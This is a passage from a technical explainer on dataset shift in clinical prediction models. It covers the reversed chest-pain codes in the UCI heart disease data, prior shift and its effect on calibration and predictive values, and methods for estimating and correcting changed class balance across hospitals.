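Two hospitals can use the same column name for measurements in different units. This often happens with cholesterol because many European laboratories report it in mmol/l, which gives numbers about 39 times smaller than the mg/dl used in the United States. Budapest's recorded values range from 85 to 603, so they are clearly in mg/dl, like Cleveland's.

Other features in these files look less comparable. The resting electrocardiogram feature has a code for probable or definite thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, which was given to 148 of 303 patients at Cleveland but only six of 294 in Budapest. The code is common among both sick and healthy patients at Cleveland, so a difference in class balance cannot explain the gap. Doctors at the two centres probably read electrocardiograms differently. Eleven Swiss patients have negative values for ST depression,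 which presumably stand for ST elevation. There are no negative values at Cleveland or Budapest, where staff may have entered elevation as 0.

The outcome codes need the same check. In the commonly used Budapest file, all 106 patients with disease have code 1, although Aha's documentation divides them among codes 1 to 4. This doesn't affect a classifier that predicts disease or no disease, but anyone using the codes to measure severity would conclude that Budapest had only the mildest cases. Hospital names can also be wrong. Kouw and Loog (2016), in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, call the Long Beach centre "Virginia", apparently because its file name contains "va", which stands for Veterans Affairs.

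The documentation lists the meanings of the chest pain codes in reverse order, an error that became known only in November 2026. It says that code 1 means typical angina, 2 atypical angina, 3 pain unrelated to angina, and 4 no chest pain. *Typical Angina, Reversed* (Pattabhi, 2026) shows that at all four sites, code 1 actually means no chest pain, 2 pain unrelated to angina, 3 atypical angina, and 4 typical angina. Typical angina is pain behind the breastbone that exertion brings on and rest relieves. The unprocessed files from Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach record these three signs separately, and 93% to 96% of patients with code 4 have all three. Of the 23 patients with code 1 at those sites, 22 have none.

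The unprocessed Cleveland file lacks the three signs, so Pattabhi turned to the original 1986 study of those patients. It includes a logistic regression on age, sex and chest pain, with a coefficient of -1.10 for pain. Refitting the model to the UCI file reproduces the study's coefficients only after the pain codes are reversed; with the codes as stored, the pain coefficient is +1.10.

This also explains why nobody noticed for more than three decades. A logistic regression learns the opposite sign, and Pattabhi found that its predictions were identical under both readings. The AUC of random forests and gradient boosting changed by at most 0.002.

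Language models are different because they read the label as text and use what they learned about chest pain in earlier training. Pattabhi asked three small open-weight models whether each Cleveland patient had heart disease, without training them on the data.

| AUC, given only age, sex and chest pain | Documented labels | Corrected labels | No chest pain label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.458 | 0.789 | 0.637 |
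| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.542 | 0.779 | 0.626 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.673 | 0.795 | 0.638 |

Qwen and Llama performed worse with the wrong label than with no label. With all 13 features, correcting the label raised the AUC by only 0.002 to 0.077, so the large losses apply to very short records. The test covered just one site, and larger models may behave differently.

The labels also mislead people who read them. In a sample of papers that explain models trained on these data, Pattabhi found 32 that state the direction of the effect of a named type of chest pain, and 25 of them have it backwards.

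The error is the same at all four centres, so it causes no shift between them. It would cause one if a developer trained a model on these files and then used it at a hospital that follows the written documentation. A patient with typical angina has code 4 in the UCI files but would have code 1 at the new hospital. In the logistic regression with a coefficient of +1.10 per code, this difference lowers the log-odds by 3.3, which divides the odds by about 27 and would reduce a predicted risk of 80% to 13%. The two hospitals' codebooks would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. The analyst would have to compare how often each code occurs and how often patients with that code have the disease, and only the second comparison needs outcomes.

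### Why a detectable difference may be harmless

An analyst can also compare two hospitals by training a classifier to tell them apart. They pool the patients, use the hospital as the outcome, and measure the AUC on patients held back from training. The higher the AUC, the easier the two hospitals are to tell apart. This method handles many features at once, and the features the classifier relies on help show where the hospitals differ.

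The rule "cholesterol is 0" separates Switzerland's patients from Cleveland's with an AUC of 1, but this doesn't show how well a heart disease classifier would work in Switzerland. If the disease classifier doesn't use cholesterol, the zeros don't affect its predictions. If it is a logistic regression with a cholesterol coefficient of, say, 0.004 per mg/dl, replacing a true value of 250 with 0 lowers the log-odds by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. The hospital classifier's AUC is the same in both cases, because it depends on P(X) at each hospital, not on how the disease classifier uses X.

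A classifier can also become less accurate when the two hospitals' features are identical. Suppose a target hospital has exactly the same patients as Cleveland but diagnoses heart disease only when a vessel has lost 70% of its diameter instead of 50%. A classifier trained to tell the hospitals apart would have an AUC of 0.5. But fewer patients would count as sick at the target hospital, so a classifier trained at Cleveland to predict heart disease would overestimate their risk. MMD computed from features alone would also miss this difference.

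An analyst who finds a feature that separates the hospitals should check how much weight the disease classifier gives it. Removing that feature and retraining the hospital classifier will reveal the next difference, which in the Swiss case might be the missing vessel counts or the small number of women.

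## What a changed class balance does to predictions

If the four heart disease centres differed only in class balance (a pure prior shift), Bayes' rule would give the exact error this causes in a classifier's probabilities.

### A constant factor in the odds

The odds of disease are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. For a patient with features x, Bayes' rule gives

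odds of disease given x = P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0) × P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)

The first ratio is the odds of disease among all the hospital's patients. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common these features are among the sick than among the healthy. Under prior shift, the likelihood ratio is the same at both hospitals, so it cancels when the target's equation is divided by the source's:

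target odds / source odds = [T / (1 - T)] / [S / (1 - S)]

Here S and T are the shares of patients with disease at the source and the target. The classifier's odds are wrong by the same factor for every patient, because that factor does not depend on the features x. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same rule for any number of classes: multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

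The odds of disease are 139/164, or 0.85, at Cleveland and 115/8, or 14.4, in Switzerland, which is 17 times as high. The table shows what predictions from a model perfectly calibrated at Cleveland would mean at the other centres.

| Prediction | Actual risk in Budapest (factor 0.67) | Actual risk at Long Beach (factor 3.4) | Actual risk in Switzerland (factor 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 28% | 65% |
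| 50% | 40% | 78% | 94% |
| 90% | 86% | 97% | 99% |

The factor is the same for every patient, but the error in percentage points depends on the prediction. In Switzerland, the error is 55 points for a patient with a prediction of 10% and 9 points for a patient with a prediction of 90%.

The error in log-odds is the same for every prediction, 2.8 for Switzerland. The calibration slope therefore stays at 1 and only the intercept a changes, so an analyst who checks only the slope will miss the error.

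Developers sometimes create a prior shift themselves. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that many medical models are deliberately trained on more balanced classes than they will meet in use. If half the training patients are sick but only 2% of the hospital's patients are, the predicted odds must be multiplied by a factor of 1/49, and a prediction of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 16%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) notes that the share of sick patients can also change with the season. The factor can therefore change within a single hospital.

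### Which measures change

Pure prior shift leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUC unchanged, because they depend only on the scores within each class. A simulation by van Amsterdam uses a single feature that follows a bell curve in each class, with an average of 0 among the healthy, an average of 1 among the sick and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The AUC is 0.76 whether 20%, 33% or 50% of patients are sick. But a model fitted where 20% are sick predicts a 20% risk for a patient with a feature value of 0.5, halfway between the two averages. Where half of patients are sick, that patient's actual risk is 50%.

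Predictive values change with class balance. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 would have different predictive values in 1,000 patients with Cleveland's class balance than in 1,000 with Switzerland's.

| | Cleveland | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 460 | 935 |
| True positives | 368 | 748 |
| False positives | 108 | 13 |
| True negatives | 432 | 52 |
| False negatives | 92 | 187 |
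| Positive predictive value | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always predicting disease | 46% | 93.5% |

A doctor who used negative results to rule out heart disease would be wrong one time in five at Cleveland but 78% of the time in Switzerland (187 of 239 negative results). A Swiss patient with a negative result is about as likely to have the disease as a Cleveland patient with a positive one.

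Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, gives no hint of this. It equals

accuracy = share with disease × sensitivity + share without disease × specificity

and stays at 80% only because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, accuracy would rise from 79% at Cleveland to 89% in Switzerland, although the classifier is no better. Flores and colleagues conclude that comparing accuracy between samples with different prevalence is generally not meaningful. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, avoids the problem. It is 80% at both hospitals in either example, and always predicting disease scores only 50%.

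The best decision threshold changes too. If a false negative is as harmful as a false positive, a hospital should treat a patient as positive when the actual risk is above 50%. More generally, the threshold is

threshold = harm of a false positive / (harm of a false positive + harm of a false negative)

so it is 20% if a false negative is four times as harmful. In Switzerland, an actual risk of 50% corresponds to a Cleveland prediction of only 5.6%, and an actual risk of 20% to a prediction of 1.5%. A Swiss hospital that kept the threshold at 50% would count every patient with a prediction between 5.6% and 50% as healthy, although each is more likely to be sick than not.

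Prior shift leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged only if the hospital keeps the same cutoff on the original score. In van Amsterdam's simulation, if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, the best cutoff on the feature is 0.5 where half the patients are sick and 1.9 where 20% are. Moving from the first cutoff to the second lowers sensitivity from 69% to 19% and raises specificity from 69% to 97%.

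If a developer knows the target hospital's class balance, the model needs good calibration only near the one prediction that corresponds to the decision threshold. Flores and colleagues note that if the class balance is uncertain, the model needs good calibration over a range of predictions. For a model trained in Cleveland that might be used at any of the other three centres, with a threshold of 50% actual risk, that range is from 5.6% (the matching prediction in Switzerland) to 60% (in Budapest).

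*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that ignoring a change in prevalence can severely damage calibration, the choice of threshold and the estimate of performance.

### The Cleveland model at the other three centres

An early test of the theory used the heart disease data. Detrano, Janosi and colleagues (1989), in *International application of a new probability algorithm*, fitted a discriminant analysis to the 303 Cleveland patients and applied it at the other three centres. For comparison, they ran CADENZA, a program that applied Bayes' rule to figures from published medical studies. Their Budapest and Swiss patient groups were larger than those in the public files, and the Swiss group had a lower share of disease (84% instead of 93.5%).

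If prior shift were the only change, the average error would be easy to predict. Let D be the average prediction for sick patients minus the average for healthy ones. For a model whose predictions are right on average at the source,

average prediction at target - T = (S - T) × (1 - D)

D is between 0 and 1 for any useful model, so the model should overestimate risk where disease is rarer than at Cleveland and underestimate it where disease is more common. The last row of the table assumes a D of 0.5, an invented but plausible value.

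| | Budapest | Long Beach | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 425 | 200 | 143 |
| Share with disease | 38% | 75% | 84% |
| Average error of the Cleveland model, in points | +10 | +5 | -7 |
| Average error of CADENZA, in points | +16 | +11 | +2 |
| Error expected from prior shift alone, in points | +4 | -15 | -19 |

Prior shift predicts the direction of the error correctly in Budapest and Switzerland but not at Long Beach. The model overestimated risk at Long Beach by 5 points although disease was far more common there than at Cleveland, and prior shift cannot produce that error for any value of D. In Budapest the model overestimated risk by 10 points. Prior shift alone could explain at most 8 of those points, although with 425 patients the other 2 could be chance.

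The Long Beach predictions are too high, so patients there must have scored higher than Cleveland patients of the same class. Sex is probably one reason. A model trained at Cleveland will tend to score men higher, because women make up a smaller share of the sick patients there than of the healthy ones, and Long Beach has far fewer women than its class balance would explain. More severe disease is a less likely explanation, since the severity codes are distributed similarly at the two centres.

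The modest average error at Long Beach is therefore probably the sum of two larger errors in opposite directions. With a D of 0.5, the change in class balance lowered the average prediction by 15 points relative to the true share, and other differences raised it by 20. Correcting only for class balance would multiply the odds by about 3.5 and raise predictions that were already too high.

Detrano and colleagues concluded that the model's probabilities were reliable and clinically useful for patients with chest pain in groups with an intermediate prevalence of disease. That conclusion is generous, because the average error can be small even when the predictions for individual patients are badly wrong.

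### Appendicitis at two German hospitals

*External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) shows the same mixture of changes in children with suspected appendicitis. It tests models trained at a specialized children's hospital in Regensburg on patients at a general hospital in Düsseldorf. The models predict whether a child has appendicitis, whether they will have surgery, and whether the appendicitis is complicated, for example by a perforation. The AUCs below are for the random forest.

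| | Regensburg | Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 430 | 301 |
| With appendicitis | 57.2% | 76.2% |
| Treated with surgery | 38.4% | 80.5% |
| With complicated appendicitis | 11.9% | 16.4% |
| AUC for appendicitis | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| AUC for surgery | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| AUC for complicated appendicitis | 0.90 | 0.75 |

For the diagnosis of appendicitis, the AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and that of gradient boosting from 0.96 to 0.83. At a threshold of 50%, the random forest's sensitivity, specificity and negative predictive value all fell. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggest that the change in prevalence may be partly responsible. This change can explain the fall in negative predictive value, since it multiplies the odds of appendicitis by 2.4 and so raises a risk of 50% to 71%. But a change in prevalence alone cannot lower sensitivity, specificity or AUC. The AUC also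 fell most for complicated appendicitis, whose prevalence changed least.

The area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity, rose from 0.92 to 0.96 for surgery even though the AUC fell by 0.09. This area depends on prevalence, and a coin flip would score 0.38 at Regensburg and 0.81 at Düsseldorf. The published areas for appendicitis itself are probably not comparable, because the original analysis may have treated children without appendicitis as the positive class at Regensburg. The coin-flip value given for that hospital is 0.43, which matches the share of children without appendicitis.

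The children's symptoms also differed between the hospitals by more than class balance can explain. Doctors found peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, in 38.4% of children at Regensburg and 64.1% at Düsseldorf. Class balance would explain the most if none of the Regensburg children without appendicitis had peritonitis. In that case, 67% of those with appendicitis had it (38.4 / 57.2). Since 76.2% of the Düsseldorf children had appendicitis, the expected peritonitis rate there is 67% of 76.2%, or 51%. The actual rate was 13 points higher, so either children of the same class were sicker at Düsseldorf or doctors there recorded the sign more readily.

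Differences in referral practice make the first explanation plausible. Around Düsseldorf, family doctors and paediatricians tended to send children to the surgeons once appendicitis was fairly clear, while Regensburg often admitted children with an uncertain diagnosis for observation. The median level of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, was 7 mg/l at Regensburg and 19 mg/l at Düsseldorf.

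Part of the fall in AUC may come from how the researchers defined the outcome. Children who had no surgery counted as having appendicitis if they had a score of at least 4 on one of two standard symptom scales and an appendix at least 6 mm wide. The models receive both scores and the width as features, so they could partly reconstruct the definition for these children. About 62% of the children at Regensburg had no surgery, compared with 20% at Düsseldorf, so this probably inflated the AUC more at Regensburg.

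The two hospitals also recorded ultrasound findings differently, and these include some of the most important features. A random forest retrained on all the Regensburg children and 80% of the Düsseldorf children had an AUC for appendicitis of 0.87 on the remaining 20%, barely above the original model's 0.85. With only about 60 test children, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why severity changes along with prevalence

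Butler and colleagues group prevalence and severity together as changes in case mix. The two often change together because many diseases are a continuum that doctors divide at a cutoff. Diabetes, for example, begins at a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/l. If one population has higher glucose than another, more of its people lie above the cutoff, and those above it tend to lie further above. A test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to the cutoff, so its sensitivity rises with prevalence. Its specificity falls because more of the healthy people are just below the cutoff.

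Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) simulated this in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* by moving the average of such a trait while keeping the cutoff fixed. Sensitivity and specificity varied by 30%, and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold. The odds change by a constant factor only if the likelihood ratios stay the same, so that rule no longer holds here.

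In Van Amsterdam's bell-curve example, the AUC rises from 0.76 to 0.86 if the sick patients at the second hospital are sicker, averaging 1.5 on the feature instead of 1. At a cutoff of 0.5, sensitivity rises from 69% to 84%, and specificity stays the same because the healthy patients have not changed.

The effect can be smaller in practice. *ECG trained artificial intelligence* reports on a model that detects poor blood supply to the heart from an electrocardiogram. Its sensitivity was 82.0% in patients with one diseased vessel, 80.4% with two and 87.6% with three, a trend that could be due to chance (p = 0.053). Even between a hospital where every patient had one diseased vessel and a hospital where every patient had three, sensitivity would differ by only about 6 points.

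Referral can change sensitivity and specificity even without a continuum. In the earlier invented example, half of 1,000 patients have heart disease, and 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have chest pain on exertion. If family doctors refer everyone with the pain and a quarter of the others, the hospital receives 425 sick patients, 400 of them with pain, and 200 healthy ones, 100 of them with pain. Prevalence rises from 50% to 68%. As a test for heart disease, the pain's sensitivity rises from 80% to 94%, its specificity falls from 80% to 50%, and its AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.72.

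However, the risk is still 80% for patients with pain and 20% for those without, because the doctors selected patients by pain alone. This is covariate shift, although an analyst who looked only at the class balance would probably call it prior shift. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of the class balances would wrongly change the probabilities to 89% and 35%.

Pure prior shift is more plausible when selection depends on something other than the features. Van Amsterdam gives the example of a blood test for a sexually transmitted disease, used first in the general public and then at an HIV clinic. The clinic's patients are there because of an earlier infection, which raises their risk of another. But the earlier infection needn't affect how the test performs in people who have the disease or in people who don't.

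The choice of patients for a study can also have a large effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection that has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study comparing patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with those from an orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, where infected and uninfected people are harder to tell apart, its sensitivity is 72% and its specificity 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have the infection, the first pair of figures gives a positive predictive value of 78% and the second gives 50%. Adjusting for prevalence doesn't remove this difference, because both calculations already use the correct 10%.

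Tests do not always become more sensitive and less specific after referral. *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings* (Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 tests before and after referral, using 156 studies. Median prevalence was 19% before referral and 32% after. All seven signs and symptoms had a higher sensitivity before referral, by 3 to 30 percentage points, although the confidence intervals overlapped for six of them. Ultrasound for sinusitis had a sensitivity 22 points lower before referral. A hospital that knows only that more of its patients are sick therefore cannot tell whether a classifier's sensitivity will rise or fall there.

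## Correcting a classifier for a changed class balance

Prior shift multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor for every patient, so a hospital can correct for it without retraining the classifier. The factor depends on the share of its patients who have the disease. The hospital may already know that share, or it can estimate it from the classifier's predictions. If it has outcomes for some local patients, it can fit the correction to those outcomes instead.

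### A known class balance

To correct a prediction, the analyst converts it to odds, multiplies the odds by the factor from Bayes' rule,

[T / (1 - T)] / [S / (1 - S)]

and converts the result back to a probability. As before, S and T are the shares of patients with disease at the source and the target. For a move from Cleveland to Switzerland the factor is about 17. A prediction of 0.30 has odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 17 gives 7.3, and 7.3 / 8.3 is a probability of 0.88.

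Lowering the decision threshold gives the same decisions without changing any predictions. A Swiss hospital could keep the Cleveland predictions and treat everyone above 0.056 as positive, since a prediction of 0.056 there corresponds to an actual risk of 0.5.

Moving the threshold is enough if staff see only a yes or no. The hospital has to correct the probabilities if doctors read them, if managers add them up to forecast the number of cases, or if different treatments call for different thresholds. A hospital that only ranks patients, for example to give its 50 scanning slots to those at highest risk, needs neither step because neither changes the patients' order.

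A large factor also magnifies small errors. Cleveland predictions of 2% and 4% become 26% and 41% in Switzerland. The factor is uncertain because the Swiss data include only eight patients without disease. The 95% interval for the share of Swiss patients with disease runs from about 88% to 97%, so the factor could be between 8 and 34, and the corrected value of the 0.30 prediction between 78% and 94%.

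S has to be the class balance of the training data. If the developer balanced the classes, S is 0.5, even if the source hospital has a different class balance.

### Estimating the class balance by expectation-maximization

Without outcomes from the target, an analyst might simply average the classifier's predictions there. Under prior shift, that average lies too close to the source's share, because every prediction still contains the source's odds. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, remove this bias with expectation-maximization (EM), a general method that alternates between estimating unobserved quantities (here, who is sick) and updating the model that depends on them. The steps are:

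1. Set T equal to S.
2. Correct every target patient's prediction with the odds factor for the current T.
3. Average the corrected predictions and use the average as the new T.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until T stops changing.

Suppose half the patients at the source hospital are sick and the classifier gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2. At the target hospital, 76% of patients get a score of 0.8.

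| Round | T at the start | High score, corrected | Low score, corrected | New T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| At convergence | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

The estimate settles at 0.93 because correcting the predictions for that share gives an average of 0.93. Each round raises the likelihood, the probability of the target's features given the assumed T.

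Convergence can be slow. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds on their simulated data, but in this example the estimate after five rounds is 0.86, which is 0.07 too low, and after ten it is 0.91. A program should therefore stop only when T has almost stopped changing, rather than after a fixed number of rounds.

### Estimating it from the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table of predicted classes against true classes. Because prior shift leaves sensitivity and the false positive rate unchanged, the share of target patients with a positive result depends only on T:

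share positive = sensitivity × T + false positive rate × (1 - T)

Solving for T gives

T = (share positive - false positive rate) / (sensitivity - false positive rate)

In the two-score example, 80% of sick source patients and 20% of healthy ones get the high score. The estimate is (0.76 - 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.93, which matches the EM estimate but takes only one step. With more than two classes, there is one such equation per class, and the analyst solves them together by inverting the matrix.

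Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true class balance as the samples grow and showed that the method works with any classifier. They acknowledge that epidemiologists published the same estimator in 1966, and Saerens and colleagues had already described it as the standard procedure.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) distinguishes this "hard" version, which counts predicted classes, from a "soft" one, which uses the predicted probabilities. For two classes and a model whose predictions are right on average at the source, the soft version reduces to

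T = S + (average prediction at target - S) / D

where D is again the average prediction for sick source patients minus the average for healthy ones. In the example D is 0.36, and 0.5 + 0.156 / 0.36 is also 0.93.

### How the estimates fail

Both methods assume that the features within each class have not changed. Suppose 80% of patients at the target hospital have the disease, and their illness is more severe, so 90% of them get the high score instead of 80%. Then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76% of all patients get the high score, as before. Both methods still return 93%, which looks plausible but is 13 points too high.

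A larger change can give an impossible estimate. If 85% of target patients got the high score, the confusion-matrix estimate would be (0.85 - 0.2) / 0.6, or 108%. If only 15% did, it would be -8%. EM estimates stay between 0% and 100%, so EM would give 100% in the first case and 0% in the second, which are just as implausible but easier to overlook. Clipping the confusion-matrix estimate to that range makes the problem easier to overlook in the same way.

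Detrano and colleagues' 1989 test of a Cleveland model would have produced both kinds of failure. The table applies the soft formula to the average predictions in that test, with S at 46% and D at 0.5, the same invented value as before.

| | Budapest | Long Beach | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 48% | 80% | 77% |
| Estimated share with disease | 50% | 114% | 108% |
| Actual share with disease | 38% | 75% | 84% |

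The exact estimates depend on D, but those for Long Beach and Switzerland would immediately show an analyst that something other than class balance had changed. The error in the Budapest estimate is harder to notice. The estimate is above Cleveland's 46% when it should be below, so using it would raise predictions that were already 10 points too high.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a check that can detect some of the cases where the method fails but its estimate looks plausible. The analyst weights each sick source patient by T / S and each healthy one by (1 - T) / (1 - S), which gives the source the target's estimated class balance. The analyst then measures the distance between the weighted source and the target by MMD. If only the class balance has changed, this distance should be no larger than chance would produce. The check needs several features, because a single two-level score can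 always match perfectly, as in the example with the sicker patients. Among the heart disease centres, the check would clearly detect the shortage of women at Long Beach.

The two hospitals must also use the same classes. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) describes a group of patients labelled under a standard that could not represent one of the tumour subtypes. None of the study's estimation and detection methods revealed this, so an analyst would have had to learn it from the documentation.

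EM also requires a well-calibrated source model. Suppose an overconfident classifier outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for two groups of patients whose actual risks at the source are 80% and 20%. EM then converges to 0.83 instead of 0.93. The confusion-matrix estimate remains 0.93 because it is calculated from the observed sensitivity and false positive rate, not the scores. The analyst can avoid EM's error by recalibrating the model on source patients not used for training, which requires no outcomes from the target. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that EM with suitable recalibration has consistently beaten confusion-matrix methods in earlier comparisons.

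The confusion-matrix method instead requires an invertible matrix. With two classes, the sensitivity must differ from the false positive rate. The formula divides by zero if the two rates are equal and magnifies errors if they are close. An error of 3 points in the share of positive results becomes 5 points when the difference between the rates is 0.6, and 30 points when it is 0.1. Estimates that swing widely from month to month are a typical symptom. The matrix can also become unusable when a disease is so rare that the classifier never predicts it. In that case, Lipton and colleagues recommend using predicted probabilities or merging the rare class with another.

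Both methods also need enough patients. With 100 target patients in the two-score example, the 95% interval around 93% runs from 79% to 107%, even if the analyst knows the sensitivity and false positive rate exactly. With 1,000 patients, it narrows to about 4 percentage points on either side. To match the precision of a chart review, the hospital would need about eight times as many patients without known outcomes. Missing measurements can also bias the estimate, so Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities*, estimate the class balance only from features that every hospital records.

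### Whether to correct at all

Correcting for a shift that has not happened can do slight harm. In a simulation by Saerens and colleagues with an unchanged class balance, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 86.9% after the EM correction. They recommend testing first whether the class balance has changed. The test compares the likelihood of the target's features at the estimated T with their likelihood at S:

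test statistic = 2 × (log-likelihood at T - log-likelihood at S)

With two classes, a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the two-score example, the statistic is 28 for 100 patients. In the simulation, with 1,000 target patients, the test found a difference in every run where the class balance had changed and in none of the ten where it had not.

A significant result does not prove that the class balance changed. The sicker patients in the earlier example would produce the same statistic of 28, as would any other change that moved the share of high scores to 76%.

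### Evaluations on medical data

Saerens and colleagues also tested both estimators on three medical datasets. For each, they trained neural networks on 50 patients from each class, then applied them to other patients from the same dataset, only 20% of whom belonged to the smaller class.

| | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Liver disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM estimate (true share 20%) | 24.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
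| Confusion-matrix estimate | 31.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
| Accuracy, uncorrected | 67.4% | 91.3% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy after EM correction | 76.3% | 92.0% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy after correction with the true share | 78.3% | 92.6% | 79.1% |

The EM correction recovered most of the accuracy that knowing the true class balance would have recovered. But assigning every patient to the larger class would be 80% accurate, which is better than any corrected model did for diabetes or liver disorders. The test was also easy because both groups were drawn from the same dataset, which guarantees that only the class balance changes.

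Correcting for class balance doesn't always help when a classifier moves between real hospitals. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, used datasets of patients from Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia. The share of patients with dengue ranged from 16% to 61% across the datasets. They fitted a logistic regression on age, white blood cell count and platelet count to each dataset and applied each model to the other datasets. Correcting for the true share of dengue patients improved the fit of the predicted probabilities in 20 of 28 transfers. In the other eight, the correction made the predictions worse even though the share was exactly right, so other differences between the datasets must have mattered more.

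Estimating the share worked poorly. The median confusion-matrix estimate was 28% too high in relative terms, and several estimates fell below 0 or above 1. The median EM estimate was 20% too high. A plain average of the uncorrected predictions had the smallest median error, 2%, but this figure is misleading because Lu and colleagues tested the datasets in both directions. An estimator that ignored the target and always returned the source's share would be too high in one direction and too low in the other, so its median error would also be near zero. Lu and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods was consistently reliable.

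Results from medical imaging are more encouraging. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* reports accurate and reliable estimates of the class balance across its 30 classification tasks. It proposes a workflow that uses these estimates to adjust a trained classifier without any outcomes from the new site. Results on the dengue datasets were probably worse because those datasets differed in far more than prevalence, including the patients' ages and how long they had been ill.

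Newer estimators have the same limitation. The method of Zhang and colleagues first counts the predicted classes of the patients the classifier is most confident about. It then goes through the rest in order of confidence, correcting each prediction for the class balance counted so far and adding the resulting class to the count. It needs less exact calibration than EM and beat it on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs. However, it also assumes an unchanged P(X | Y), and it needs a classifier that is nearly always right when confident, which many clinical classifiers are not. In the two-score example it would return about 76% instead of 93%, because it would count every patient with a high score as sick and every other patient as healthy.

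### Refitting the intercept on local outcomes

A hospital that can obtain outcomes for some of its own patients has a simpler option. It keeps the model's log-odds and adds a constant a:

corrected log-odds = a + predicted log-odds

To refit the intercept, the analyst chooses a so that the average corrected prediction for the local sample equals the observed share of sick patients. Under pure prior shift, a is the logarithm of the odds factor. But refitting removes the average error whatever its cause, so it does not assume prior shift. At Long Beach, refitting would have lowered the predictions, whereas the odds correction would have raised them.

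In the example with the sicker patients, the source model gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Of the target patients, 80% have the disease, and 90% of those with the disease get the high score.

| | Factor | Risk at high score | Risk at low score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk | | 95% | 33% | 80% |
| Uncorrected | 1 | 80% | 20% | 66% |
| Odds correction, true share known | 4 | 94% | 50% | 84% |
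| Odds correction, share estimated without outcomes | 14 | 98% | 78% | 93% |
| Refitted intercept | 2.9 | 92% | 42% | 80% |

Correcting with the estimated share does the most harm. At a threshold of 50%, it would classify every patient with a low score as positive, although two thirds of them are healthy. Correcting with the known share gives better probabilities and also provides a check for other changes. Under pure prior shift, the corrected predictions should average T, so an average of 84% when T is 80% means that something else has changed.

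Refitting the intercept corrects the average predicted risk, but the model still overestimates the risk at the low score and underestimates it at the high one, because adding a constant cannot change the slope. Platt scaling, which fits both an intercept and a slope to local outcomes, would correct both errors here. Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate neural networks, multiplies the log-odds by a number but adds no constant, so a prediction of 50% stays at 50% and the method cannot correct for prior shift.

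*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) compared an odds correction with Platt scaling on 45,878 patients in Boston. The model, EchoNext-Mini, came from a New York hospital and uses an electrocardiogram to estimate a patient's risk of each of 11 heart conditions and of having at least one. As released, it predicted an average risk of 28% to 42% for each condition, even for those that fewer than 2% of patients had. It did almost the same on its own New York test data, so the move between hospitals did not cause the problem. The model behaved as if it had been trained on balanced classes, and Otabor and colleagues adjusted its predicted odds from a share of 50% to each condition's share in the training data.

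| | Weak left ventricle | Aortic stenosis | Weak right ventricle | Fluid around the heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston patients with the condition | 16.0% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.6% |
| Average error as released, in points | +23.8 | +35.4 | +29.8 | +38.2 |
| Average error after odds correction | +5.6 | -0.5 | +5.5 | +1.6 |
| Brier skill after odds correction | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | -0.06 |
| Brier skill after Platt scaling | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

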